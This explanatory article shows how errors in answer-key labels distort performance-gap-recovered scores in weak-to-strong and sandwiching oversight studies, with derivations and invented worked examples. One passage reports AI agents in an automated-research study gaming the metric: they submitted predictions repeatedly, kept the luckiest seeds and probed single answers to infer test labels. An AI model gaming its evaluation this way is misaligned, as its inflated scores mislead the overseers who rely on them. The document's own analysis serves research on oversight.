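# How errors in reference labels affect performance-gap-recovered scores

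## What the ratio measures and where reference labels enter it

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio used in research on the oversight of AI systems. It measures how much of a strong model's attainable performance a weaker supervisor can bring out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were working on part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is that people may some day have to supervise models that know more than they do. Nobody could study this directly, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and had it teach a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the goal of increasing PGR.

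Computing performance gap recovered (PGR) takes three test scores, each obtained by comparing a system's answers with an answer key. The entries in that key are the reference labels, which a study treats as correct whether or not they are. Most papers call them "ground truth". Reference labels in real datasets contain errors, and their effect on PGR depends on where in the experiment they occur.

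### The experiment in three training runs

All three runs use fine-tuning, which means further training, on a specific task, of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data. For a given task Burns and colleagues do the following:

1. They fine-tune a small model on reference labels. Its accuracy on the test set is the weak score, W. The small model then answers a further batch of items that it did not train on, and these answers become the weak labels.
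2. They fine-tune a large model on the weak labels, mistakes included. This model is the student, and its accuracy is the student score, S.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on reference labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling score, C.

Burns and colleagues converted their 22 language datasets to yes/no classification and split each one in half, keeping items that share a question or a premise in the same half. They trained the weak supervisor, a small model, on one half and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. Labels for items it was trained on would have looked better than its ability warrants. The weak labels are probabilities rather than plain answers, so the student also learns from the supervisor's confidence.

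The chess version used 50,000 puzzles for the weak model, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. In the remaining task, reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred. The weak model again got half of the data. Later papers split their data the same way, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), which draws at most 20,000 items per task.

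### What the values mean

The definition is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

The numerator of PGR is the student's gain over the weak supervisor (N), and the denominator is the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling (D). If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the gain is 10 points, the gap is 20 points, and PGR is 0.50.

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor. A PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling run, but in the example, a student with that score still gets one item in ten wrong. C is the measured score of one way of training on reference labels, and another way might do better. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) therefore goes further than the formula supports when it describes a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver.

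If the ceiling is above the weak score, a negative PGR means the student scored below its supervisor. Lang and colleagues report an example on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Their weak model scored 64.91% and their ceiling 89.91%. A student trained with an extra term that rewards confidence in its own answers scored 62.22%, so its PGR is −2.69 / 25.00, or about −0.11. Negative values are not rare when the test data do not resemble the training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that students scored below their supervisors for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

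Values above 1 are harder to interpret because they can mean either that the student beat the ceiling or that the ceiling scored below the weak teacher and the student scored lower still. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same formula for mathematical reasoning, has examples of both. On one benchmark, the weak teacher scored 77.8%, the ceiling 80.6% and the student 80.8%, so the ratio is 3.0 / 2.8, or 1.07. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the teacher scored 65.0% and the ceiling only 60.0%, which makes the gap negative. A student at 57.5% gets −7.5 / −5.0, or 1.50, while a better student at 62.5% gets 0.50. Readers need W, S and C to tell the two situations apart.

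### Four places where reference labels enter

Reference labels first enter when the weak supervisor trains on them. Errors in these labels can lower W. They can also reach the student, even though it never trains on reference labels in the basic design, because a weak supervisor that has learned a wrong answer will repeat it in the weak labels.

The ceiling run also uses reference labels, training the strong model on them directly. If many of the labels are wrong, the strong model may learn some of the mistakes, and C would then no longer measure what the model could do with good supervision.

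Reference labels are next used in scoring, which affects W, S and C at once because all three systems are scored on the same test. If a test label is wrong, every system that gave the correct answer loses credit, and every system that matched the label gains it.

The last way reference labels can enter the ratio is through the choice of settings and of which saved version of a model (checkpoint) to score. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, which keeps reference labels out of the decision. On chess and reward modelling they did not stop early. As a diagnostic, they also tried what they call cheating, which uses the test set's reference labels to pick the stopping point. This raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language tasks it raised PGR by 10 points over early stopping on weak labels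 and by 15 over the end of training. Using reference labels to choose a checkpoint can therefore change PGR substantially even if every label is right.

The same thing happens more slowly whenever researchers adjust their method after seeing test results. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against ground truth many times while developing methods, and as a safeguard they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The case in Wen and colleagues was more extreme because their agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which in effect made the test set a validation set (data for choosing between models). Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed a single answer and inferred its reference label from whether PGR went up or down, a method that copies incorrect labels along with correct ones.

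Some methods, though legitimate, give label errors a more direct route to S than the basic three-run design does. One variant that Yuan and colleagues test trains the student only on teacher solutions whose final answer matches the reference answer. Lang and colleagues train a classifier on the reference labels of other datasets to predict whether the strong model can answer a question correctly.

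### Sandwiching, and who reports a ratio

Sandwiching is an older, similar proposal in which people do the supervising. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested practising on models that already know more about some subject than the people who oversee them. Her example was getting good health advice from GPT-3. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the technique under study to try to get reliable answers from the model, without help or materials from the experts. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge the result.

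The ratio carries over easily, with the unaided non-expert's score as W, the assisted non-expert's score as S, the expert's score as C, and the answer key as the reference labels. In the full design, the experts also align a model under their own supervision and compare it with the one the non-experts produced. The expert-aligned model is even closer to the ceiling run than the expert's own score is.

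Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version. They used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key and left the experts out, which gives W and S but no C. They report accuracies and differences in percentage points (up to 36 over unaided performance), so calculating a ratio requires a value of C from elsewhere. Setting C to 100% makes the ratio (S − W) / (1 − W), the share of the non-experts' errors that the assistance removed. This assumes a perfect key, because an expert who is always right would score only 95% against a key with 5% wrong answers.

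W depends partly on the researchers' choices here too. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person did too well alone, scoring 84% on the exam questions against 57% for the others. This was reasonable, since such a person is hardly a non-expert, but excluding people for doing well lowers W and widens the gap.

In their weak-to-strong papers, Burns and colleagues, Lang and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues all report PGR. Debate studies, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers in front of a less informed judge, tend to report judge accuracy instead, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) do. A reader can compute PGR from these accuracies only if the researchers ran the necessary baselines.

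A common baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, the usual set-up has the adviser argue for the correct answer only half of the time. Consultancy accuracy is therefore no substitute for W, since a judge with a misleading adviser may do worse than a judge with none. Better candidates exist:

- *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also covers direct question-answering, so the judge model's own answers can serve as W and the stronger model's as a provisional C.
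- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate begins, which is a W.
- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a condition where the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer, which again can serve as W.
- In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot, so the natural C is the accuracy of a judge who has read it.

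Sometimes a paper gives only the difference between two methods' scores. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative alternative and finds the alternative 6.3% ahead for the weakest judge and slightly behind for stronger ones. These are differences in the student score, S. If both methods share the same W and C, the difference in their PGRs is the difference in S divided by D, so it cannot be calculated without D.

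### Ratios of the same form

Two other metrics are related to PGR. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines "supervision gap recovered" for models that learn from easy questions and are then tested on hard ones. Yuan and colleagues call their metric "reasoning gap recovered".

| Ratio | Score in the place of W | Score in the place of S | Score in the place of C |
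|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered | Small model, reference labels | Large model, weak labels | Large model, reference labels |
| Supervision gap recovered | Large model, no training examples | Same model, easy examples | Same model, hard examples |
| Reasoning gap recovered | Small teacher after reinforcement learning | Larger student, imitating the teacher's solutions | Same student after reinforcement learning |
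| Sandwiching | Non-expert alone | Non-expert with assistance | Expert |

The ratios are calculated the same way, but their values are not interchangeable. Hase and colleagues used an untrained strong model as their baseline because, in their experiments, it could greatly outperform a trained weaker one. With a higher baseline, the same student and ceiling give a lower ratio. Their ceiling model is also trained on hard examples, which people label less reliably than easy ones. If those labeling errors lower C, the ratio rises without any improvement in the student. In reasoning gap recovered, the student and ceiling differ in training method as well as supervision, so a value below 1 can reflect either difference.

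### Kinds of label error

The label error rate, e, is the share of items whose reference label is wrong. That one number hides most of what matters. Suppose instead that each item has its own probability of a wrong label, which may depend on its content and on its true class. The kinds of error then look like this (the examples are invented):

- Random error has the same probability for every item, whatever any model would answer. An annotator hits the wrong key once in fifty items.
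- Class-dependent error has a probability that varies with the true class only. Moderators pass 10% of toxic comments as harmless but flag just 1% of harmless ones as toxic.
- Item-dependent error has a probability that varies with the content. Annotators mislabel long passages more often than short ones.
- Systematic error follows a pattern that a model trained on the labels can learn. The key marks every film review containing the word "not" as negative.

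These categories overlap. An error is systematic if a model can learn its pattern, and item-dependent errors may or may not have a learnable one. If annotators guess on long passages, there is no rule to learn, but the errors are still not random in the sense that matters for PGR, because models probably struggle with the same passages. Difficulty is likely the most common source of item-dependent error. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students get as many as 40% of sufficiently specific physics problems wrong.

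Data preparation can also change the error rate. When Burns and colleagues turn a multiple-choice question into yes/no items, they keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a four-option question has one keyed answer, and the key is wrong. The keyed answer becomes a "yes" item with a wrong label. The "no" item comes from the other three options, and if it is chosen at random, it has a one-in-three chance of being the true answer, in which case its label is also wrong. Each wrongly keyed question therefore produces an average of 4/3 wrong labels across its two items, so a 6% error rate among questions becomes 4% among items, and some of the wrong labels come in pairs. In reward modelling, it is less clear what counts as an error, because the reference label only records which reply a labeller preferred.

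The errors discussed here are in the reference labels. Weak labels usually contain far more errors, but the experiment introduces those on purpose. A weak supervisor with 70% accuracy is supposed to get about three labels in ten wrong. The second run tests whether the student can do better than the labels it was trained on, so correcting those labels would defeat the experiment. Correcting the reference labels improves it. In this literature "noisy labels" often means the weak ones, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

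The same terms describe errors in both weak labels and reference labels. Burns and colleagues call the errors in their weak labels "instance-dependent" (item-dependent) and harder to deal with than uniform noise, and they warn that a student may imitate errors that are systematic and easy to learn. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found estimates how often the weak teacher errs in each class as a function of an item's features. If the error rates don't depend on those features, the error is class-dependent, and if the rates are also equal in the two classes, it is random.

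Researchers count weak-label errors by comparing weak labels with reference labels, so their counts also mix up the two sorts of error. Suppose a weak supervisor agrees with the reference labels on 70% of yes/no items, and the reference labels are wrong on 5% of items. The supervisor's true accuracy is 65% if it shares all of the reference labels' mistakes and 75% if it shares none.

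## Working out whether errors in the test labels cancel

A test set with 10% wrong labels can still give exactly the right PGR. It can also give 0.41 when the true value is 0.64. The error rate alone doesn't decide between the two, because what matters is how the wrong labels line up with the three systems' answers. (The worked examples below are invented, and their arithmetic comes from no study.)

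### Which items count

In a two-class task, the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling either all agree on an item or split two against one. If they agree, all three get the same score, so the item adds nothing to the gain N or the gap D, even if its label is wrong.

The other items fall into three disagreement groups, according to which system differs from the other two. In the group where only the weak supervisor differs, x_W is the number of labels that match the student and the ceiling minus the number that match the weak supervisor. In the group where only the student differs, x_S is the number of labels that match the student minus the number that don't. In the group where only the ceiling differs, x_C is the number of labels that match the ceiling minus the number that match the weak supervisor and the student.

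- x_W counts in both N and D. The student and the ceiling gave the same answer, so they gain or lose on the weak supervisor together.
- x_S counts in N only. The weak supervisor and the ceiling gave the same answer, so the distance between them stays where it was.
- x_C counts in D only, since the student and the weak supervisor gave the same answer.

Therefore

PGR = (x_W + x_S) / (x_W + x_C)

This is an exact count and assumes nothing about the labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the three systems disagree on 340 of them:

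| System that differs | Items | What the labels match | Net count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 160 | 140 student and ceiling, 20 weak supervisor | x_W = 120 |
| Student | 60 | 20 student, 40 weak supervisor and ceiling | x_S = −20 |
| Ceiling | 120 | 100 ceiling, 20 weak supervisor and student | x_C = 80 |

PGR is (120 − 20) / (120 + 80), or 0.50. If all three systems match the label on 620 of the remaining 660 items, their scores are 70%, 80% and 90%. If 40 of those 620 labels are wrong, correcting them lowers every score by 4 points and leaves PGR at 0.50.

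Ten wrong labels among the 340, however, can change PGR. Correcting a label changes a net count by two, because the label stops matching one answer and starts matching the other. If the ten labels are in the student's group and should have matched the student, x_S rises from −20 to 0 and the true PGR is 0.60. If they are in the ceiling's group and wrongly match the ceiling, the true PGR is 100 / 180, or 0.56. If they are in the weak supervisor's group and wrongly match the other two, it is 80 / 180, or 0.44. So errors in 1% of the test labels can move PGR by 0.1 or leave it unchanged.

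*Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) contains a related theorem about using noisy labels to identify which of two classifiers is the true one. The labels provide information in proportion to the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree, so items on which they agree provide none there too.

### More than two classes, and free-form answers

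The three-group count covers the yes/no language tasks of Burns and colleagues. With more than two classes there are two complications. A label may match neither of the answers that the systems gave, in which case the item counts as zero. And all three systems may give different answers. In that case a label that matches the student adds one to N, a label that matches the ceiling adds one to D, and a label that matches the weak supervisor takes one from both. If m_W, m_S and m_C are the numbers of such labels, then

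PGR = (x_W + x_S + m_S − m_W) / (x_W + x_C + m_C − m_W)

In a task with more than two classes, items on which all three systems agree still add nothing. A wrong label can distort the result less than in a two-class task, because the right answer may be one that no system gave. Correcting the label then changes a net count by one instead of two.

Some generative tasks reduce to this case. For example, the answer key for a mathematics problem with a single final answer works like a class label, with a great many possible classes. Essays, summaries and most code have no such key, so a person or another model has to grade each output. A grading error then applies to one system's output rather than to the item. Two systems can give the same answer in different words and get different grades, so agreement between systems no longer keeps errors from changing the ratio. Errors can still cancel, but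 only if the grader is equally accurate on all three systems.

### Why random errors cancel

Take a two-class test with random label errors at rate e. A system with true accuracy A can match the label in two ways. It can be right on a correctly labelled item, with probability A × (1 − e). Or it can be wrong on a wrongly labelled item, with probability (1 − A) × e, since with two classes a wrong answer and a wrong label are always the same answer. Adding the two gives

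measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × A

The e at the front is the same for all three systems, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. The factor (1 − 2e) multiplies both N and D, so it disappears in the division. With 10% random errors, true scores of 70%, 80% and 90% become expected scores of 66%, 74% and 82%. The gain shrinks from 10 points to 8, the gap from 20 to 16, and the ratio is 0.50 before and after. (This is about expected values. On a finite test the smaller gap also makes the ratio less precise.)

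This assumption is stricter than it has to be, because the error rate on items where all three systems agree doesn't matter. Errors cancel if their rate is the same in all three disagreement groups and, within each group, they fall equally often on labels that favour either side. They still cancel if the rate in those groups is far above the test's average, as it probably is if labels tend to be wrong on difficult items.

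For K classes the simplest assumption is that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes (symmetric error) and that e is the same for every item (uniform error). The line becomes

measured accuracy = e / (K − 1) + (1 − Ke / (K − 1)) × A

and N and D again shrink by the same factor. They shrink less than with two classes, because a system's wrong answer now seldom coincides with the wrong label. With 10% errors the factor is 0.80 for two classes and 0.87 for four, and it approaches 0.90 as the number of classes grows.

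Toner and Storkey derived this line, in terms of error rates instead of accuracies, and tested it in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024). They trained a neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after changing 36% of the labels, with each wrong digit equally likely. They compared its accuracy on noisy and clean labels after each pass through the data, and the results fell almost exactly on the line. At that error rate, a perfect network would score 64% on the noisy labels, and the difference in accuracy between any two networks would shrink to 60% of its true size.

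### Only uniform, symmetric errors guarantee the right order

Toner and Storkey also proved a converse. Suppose you want a guarantee that the classifier with the best score on noisy labels is truly the best one, whatever the data are and whichever classifiers you compare. Uniform symmetric errors, at a rate below (K − 1) / K, give that guarantee, and no other kind of error does. The proof goes roughly like this:

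1. Put all the data at a single point, and let two classifiers predict different classes there. Noisy scores rank them correctly only if the errors never change which of two classes is the more probable.
2. Suppose all classes are equally probable before the errors. They have to be equally probable afterwards, or the errors would break a tie.
3. Suppose instead that one class is certain. All the others are tied at zero and have to stay tied, so mislabelled items from that class must spread evenly over the others.
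4. Steps 2 and 3 together force every kind of mislabelling to be equally likely, which means that the errors are symmetric at that point.
5. The rate must also be the same at every point. If it varies, a classifier's measured score depends on whether its correct answers fall on items with reliable labels, and for some data this will put two classifiers in the wrong order.

PGR depends on the sizes of the differences between systems' scores, so ranking the systems correctly is not enough. If two systems can swap places in the ranking, N or D can change sign.

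Without a guarantee, a particular test may or may not go wrong, and Toner and Storkey found examples of both. They trained decision trees of increasing depth on data with 42% pairwise errors, where each class gets mistaken for one particular other class. The depth that scored best on noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked almost together. Across ten datasets and six training objectives, choosing when to stop training by noisy labels worked about as well as choosing by clean ones in 93% of settings, which their theory could not explain. These network results are less reassuring for PGR because they come from comparing successive versions of one network during one training run, while W, S and C come from models of different sizes or from different training labels, so their mistakes may differ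 a lot more.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a more optimistic theorem. Even if the error rate depends on the true class, a perfect classifier still gets the highest expected score, 1 − e, as long as the correct label remains the most probable one for every class. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that two imperfect systems will be ranked correctly, and weak supervisors and students are not close to perfect.

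A bound from Toner and Storkey can be used to estimate how much asymmetric errors could matter at realistic rates. If R is a system's measured error rate and e is the label error rate, the system's true error rate lies between (R − e) / (1 − e − t_min) and (R − e) / (1 − e − t_max), where t_min and t_max are the smallest and largest probabilities of any particular mislabelling. The bound assumes that every item has one true class and that all classes have the same set of mislabelling probabilities. Take a three-class task with 10% label errors, all of them pairwise, so that t_min is 0 and t_max is 0.10. Measured scores of 66%, 74% and 82% give a PGR of 0.50, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.61. It is lowest when the student makes only the kind of mistakes the annotators make and the other two systems make none of that kind, because the student then gets credit for matching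 wrong labels.

Real label errors probably fall between symmetric and pairwise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared a test set's labels with those of an independent labeller. On 33 multiple-choice items where the labels differed, the independent labeller picked the class's usual confusable partner 16 times, or 11 times on a stricter count.

### When some items have worse labels than others

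Error rates that vary with difficulty are the most likely way for the cancellation to fail. Divide the test into groups of items, and suppose that errors are random within each group but that the rate differs between groups. Each group g then has its own ratio, PGR_g, which its own errors leave unchanged. The measured PGR for the whole test is a weighted average of these ratios, with weights

w_g = share of items × (1 − 2e_g) × gap in the group

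The true PGR uses the same weights without the middle factor. Label errors therefore reduce the weight of groups where they are common, which moves the measured ratio towards the ratio for the groups with clean labels.

Here is an example with two equal halves:

| | W | S | C | Wrong labels | PGR in the half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 85% | 93% | 95% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Hard half | 55% | 60% | 75% | 20% | 0.25 |
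| Whole test, true scores | 70% | 76.5% | 85% | | 0.43 |
| Whole test, measured scores | 69% | 74.5% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 |

The true weights are 5 for the easy half (half of the items times a gap of 10 points) and 10 for the hard half, which gives a score of (5 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.25) / 15, or 0.43. The errors reduce the hard half's weight to 6, which raises the score to (5 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.25) / 11, or 0.50. The score rises without any change in the student because the errors reduce the weight of the items where the student recovered least.

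With more errors in the hard half the ratio keeps climbing:

| Wrong labels in the hard half | Weight of the hard half | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 |

Whether the errors raise or lower the ratio depends on where the student does well. If it recovered more of the gap on hard items than on easy ones, the same errors would lower the ratio. If it recovered the same share of the gap everywhere, the errors would not change the ratio, however uneven they were. As long as every group has a positive gap, the measured ratio stays between the lowest and highest group ratios. If the ceiling scores below the weak supervisor in some group, that group has a negative weight, and the measured ratio can fall outside that range.

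Toner and Storkey describe the same effect without dividing the items into groups. If the error rate varies from item to item, the straight line acquires an extra term, and for two classes it is

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × A − 2 × covariance

where e is the average error rate and the covariance is between an item's error rate and the system's chance of being right on it. Systems are usually right less often on badly labelled items, so the covariance is negative and the measured score comes out above the line. In the example the line predicts 66%, 71.2% and 78%, and the measured scores are higher by 3, 3.3 and 2 points. The ceiling gets the smallest bonus because it is right on many hard items and loses credit whenever their labels are wrong. The errors cancel if all three systems get the same bonus, but here the bonuses differ.

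Some evidence suggests that doubtful labels cluster on items that models find hard. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the trained classifier was wrong on 39.9% of the 37 items where the two labellers differed and on 12.2% of the others. This contrast partly exaggerates how hard the 37 items are, because answers were counted as wrong if they differed from the original label, which may itself be wrong on contested items. Counting an answer as correct if it matched either labeller raised the classifier's accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%. That change is small for an accuracy score, but a gap of 5 or 10 points is sensitive to changes of that size if they don't affect all three systems equally.

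### When one class has worse labels than the other

Class-dependent errors are a special case of the weighted average in which the classes are the groups. Take the moderators who pass 10% of toxic comments and flag 1% of harmless ones, and suppose that half of the comments are toxic. The systems score as follows:

| | Weak | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on toxic comments | 60% | 85% | 90% |
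| Accuracy on harmless comments | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| True accuracy overall | 75% | 82.5% | 92.5% |

The true PGR is 7.5 / 17.5, or 0.43. All of the student's improvement is on toxic comments, where the bad labels are, so the measured gain is 5.1 points, the measured gap is 14.45 points, and the measured PGR is 0.35.

A simple remedy here is to compute W, S and C as balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on the items labelled positive and its accuracy on the items labelled negative. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) explains that plain accuracy stops being robust once the error rate depends on the class, but that balanced accuracy can still be optimized from the corrupted data. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing that the classifier with the highest balanced accuracy on such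 labels also has the highest on clean ones.

Those results concern which classifier is best. A stronger result holds for PGR computed from balanced accuracy, which stays the same if the errors depend only on the class. Let α be the share of items labelled positive that are really negative, and β the share of items labelled negative that are really positive. Every difference in balanced accuracy then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − α − β, which cancels in the ratio, as 1 − 2e does for random errors. In the moderation example, the factor is about 0.90, and the ratio returns to 0.43.

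However, balanced accuracy isn't safer in general. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that when the error rate depends on an item's content and stays below one half, the best classifier for plain accuracy is the same on noisy and clean labels, but that this doesn't hold for balanced error. If harmless comments were also mislabelled more often when they contained slang, neither score would be reliable.

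### When a grader takes the place of the key

A grader of free-form answers can fail correct answers or pass incorrect ones. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader model that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. With those rates, a system's measured score is 0.3 + 0.6 × its true accuracy. True scores of 70%, 80% and 90% become measured scores of 72%, 78% and 84%, and PGR is 0.50 whether it is calculated from the true scores or the measured ones.

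Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, both show that a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems multiplies the true difference between them by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This factor cancels in PGR. If the grader's sensitivity or specificity differs between the systems, the measured difference gains an extra term that doesn't cancel and doesn't shrink with more test items. In Schultzberg's example, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is 3 points less sensitive to the better system's correct answers, so a real improvement of 2 points shows up as a loss of 0.25 points.

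In the running example, the same grader turns true scores of 70%, 80% and 90% into 64.5%, 73% and 81.5% if it treats all three models equally. If it is 3 points less sensitive to the student's answers only, the student's score drops to 70.6% and PGR falls from 0.50 to 0.36. The grader may be more likely to treat the student and the ceiling alike, since they are copies of one model, and the smaller weak supervisor differently. Then N and D are off by the same number of points. For example, if the grader passes 10% of the weak supervisor's wrong answers instead of 5%, W rises to 66% and PGR falls to 0.45.

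Differences much larger than 3 points do occur. Fiedler used two models to grade two others on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which the graded models' true accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Their sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, close to guessing, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. In mathematics, the graders' accuracy did not differ clearly between the two models, but they still scored Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind when it was truly 0.3 points ahead. An error of that size would hide many weak-to-strong gaps.

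Graders can also be more accurate on some parts of a test than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this can bias an evaluation, and proposes a correction that can estimate the grader's error rates separately for different kinds of output. The weighted average applies to PGR again, with sensitivity + specificity − 1 in place of 1 − 2e.

### When the ceiling has learned the errors

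The ceiling run usually trains on labels from the same source as the test labels. If the ceiling model learns a pattern of errors from them, it will repeat those errors on the test, where they are scored as correct because the test labels contain the same errors.

Suppose 10% of the test labels are wrong in a two-class task. On the correctly labelled items, the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. On the wrongly labelled items, the weak supervisor and the student each match the wrong label 40% of the time, and the ceiling model matches it 80% of the time.

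| | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 67% | 76% | 89% | 9 / 22 = 0.41 |
| True score | 69% | 78% | 83% | 9 / 14 = 0.64 |

The ceiling's measured score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80%, or 89%. But agreeing with a wrong label means being wrong, so its true score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 83%. Eight of the 22 points in the measured gap come from the ceiling copying the annotators' mistakes, and the student looks worse because it didn't copy them. A reader couldn't detect this from the three measured scores.

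In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers until they fitted every label, right or wrong. They argue that such a network reproduces the error pattern on new items, so if 10% of the cats in the training set are labelled "dog", it will call about 10% of new cats dogs. In *TrustNet*, Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues (2020) extended the resulting formulas for test accuracy to other error patterns, including ones that affect only some classes. The largest gap between predicted and measured accuracy was about 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the pattern.

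In both papers the errors were synthetic and fell independently on training and test items, which is the harmless case for scoring. With two classes and 10% random errors, the formula in Chen, Liao and colleagues gives a network a true accuracy of 90% and a measured accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The straight line for random errors also gives 82% for a system with a true accuracy of 90%. The network errs at the same rate as the labels, but its errors are independent of those in the test labels. If an item's content determines whether its label is wrong, a network that learns the rule perfectly will have a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 90%.

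Students can learn errors too. Burns and colleagues made several sets of artificial weak labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. They flipped reference labels at random, on the longest or shortest items, or on items where the ceiling model was unsure or confidently correct. Student performance varied widely between the sets. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes, while students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving. These were errors in weak labels, which can include mistakes that the supervisor learned from the annotators.

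The general rule needs the rate at which each system agrees with the wrong labels. Write a_W, a_S and a_C for these rates. In a two-class task the measured gain is too large by 2e × (a_S − a_W), and the measured gap is too large by 2e × (a_C − a_W). The two distortions leave the ratio alone if

(a_S − a_W) / (a_C − a_W)

equals the PGR on the correctly labelled items. Random errors satisfy this automatically. Systems with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% agree with randomly wrong labels 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and −10 / −20 is 0.50, the same as 10 / 20. The errors also cancel if all three systems agree with the wrong labels equally often.

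Anything else moves the ratio. The next table keeps the 10% error rate and the accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% on correctly labelled items, and changes only who agrees with the wrong labels:

| Systems that share the label errors | Agreement with wrong labels (W, S, C) | Measured PGR | True PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling | 40%, 40%, 80% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
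| Weak supervisor | 80%, 40%, 40% | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Student | 40%, 80%, 40% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Student and ceiling | 40%, 80%, 80% | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Weak supervisor and student | 80%, 80%, 40% | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Errors in the test labels push the ratio up when the student shares them and at least one of the other two systems does not. The student and the ceiling might share them because they start as the same model. If that model has already learned a popular misconception that the annotators also hold, both will score too well relative to the weak supervisor. The weak supervisor and the student might share them if the supervisor learned the annotators' mistakes and passed them on to the student. The ceiling would then have to avoid those mistakes, which is hard to imagine if it trained on the same labels, unless the strong model had already learned enough to avoid them. This could easily happen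 in a sandwiching study, though. If ordinary people wrote the answer key, the non-experts will make the key's mistakes both with and without assistance, and some of the expert's correct answers will be marked wrong.

Cases where only the student shares the errors are probably rare, except when the method uses the reference answers to select the student's training examples.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric* proves that if errors depend only on the true class, no system can expect to score above 1 − e, so a score above that limit is a warning sign. If 10% of the test labels are wrong and the ceiling model scores 95%, it must have learned something about the errors, unless chance explains the excess over 90%. A ceiling model that scores below the limit may have learned them too. In the first example, it scored 89%, one point under the limit, and the measured gap was still 8 points too wide.

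## Choosing a ceiling and checking that it is one

A ceiling model that copies errors in the test labels scores too high. Errors in its training labels can make it score too low, which raises PGR. Suppose that on a clean test the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 77%, and the ceiling model would score 90% if trained on clean labels. PGR is then 7 / 20, or 0.35. If errors in the training labels lower the ceiling model's score to 84%, PGR becomes 7 / 14, or 0.50, for the same student.

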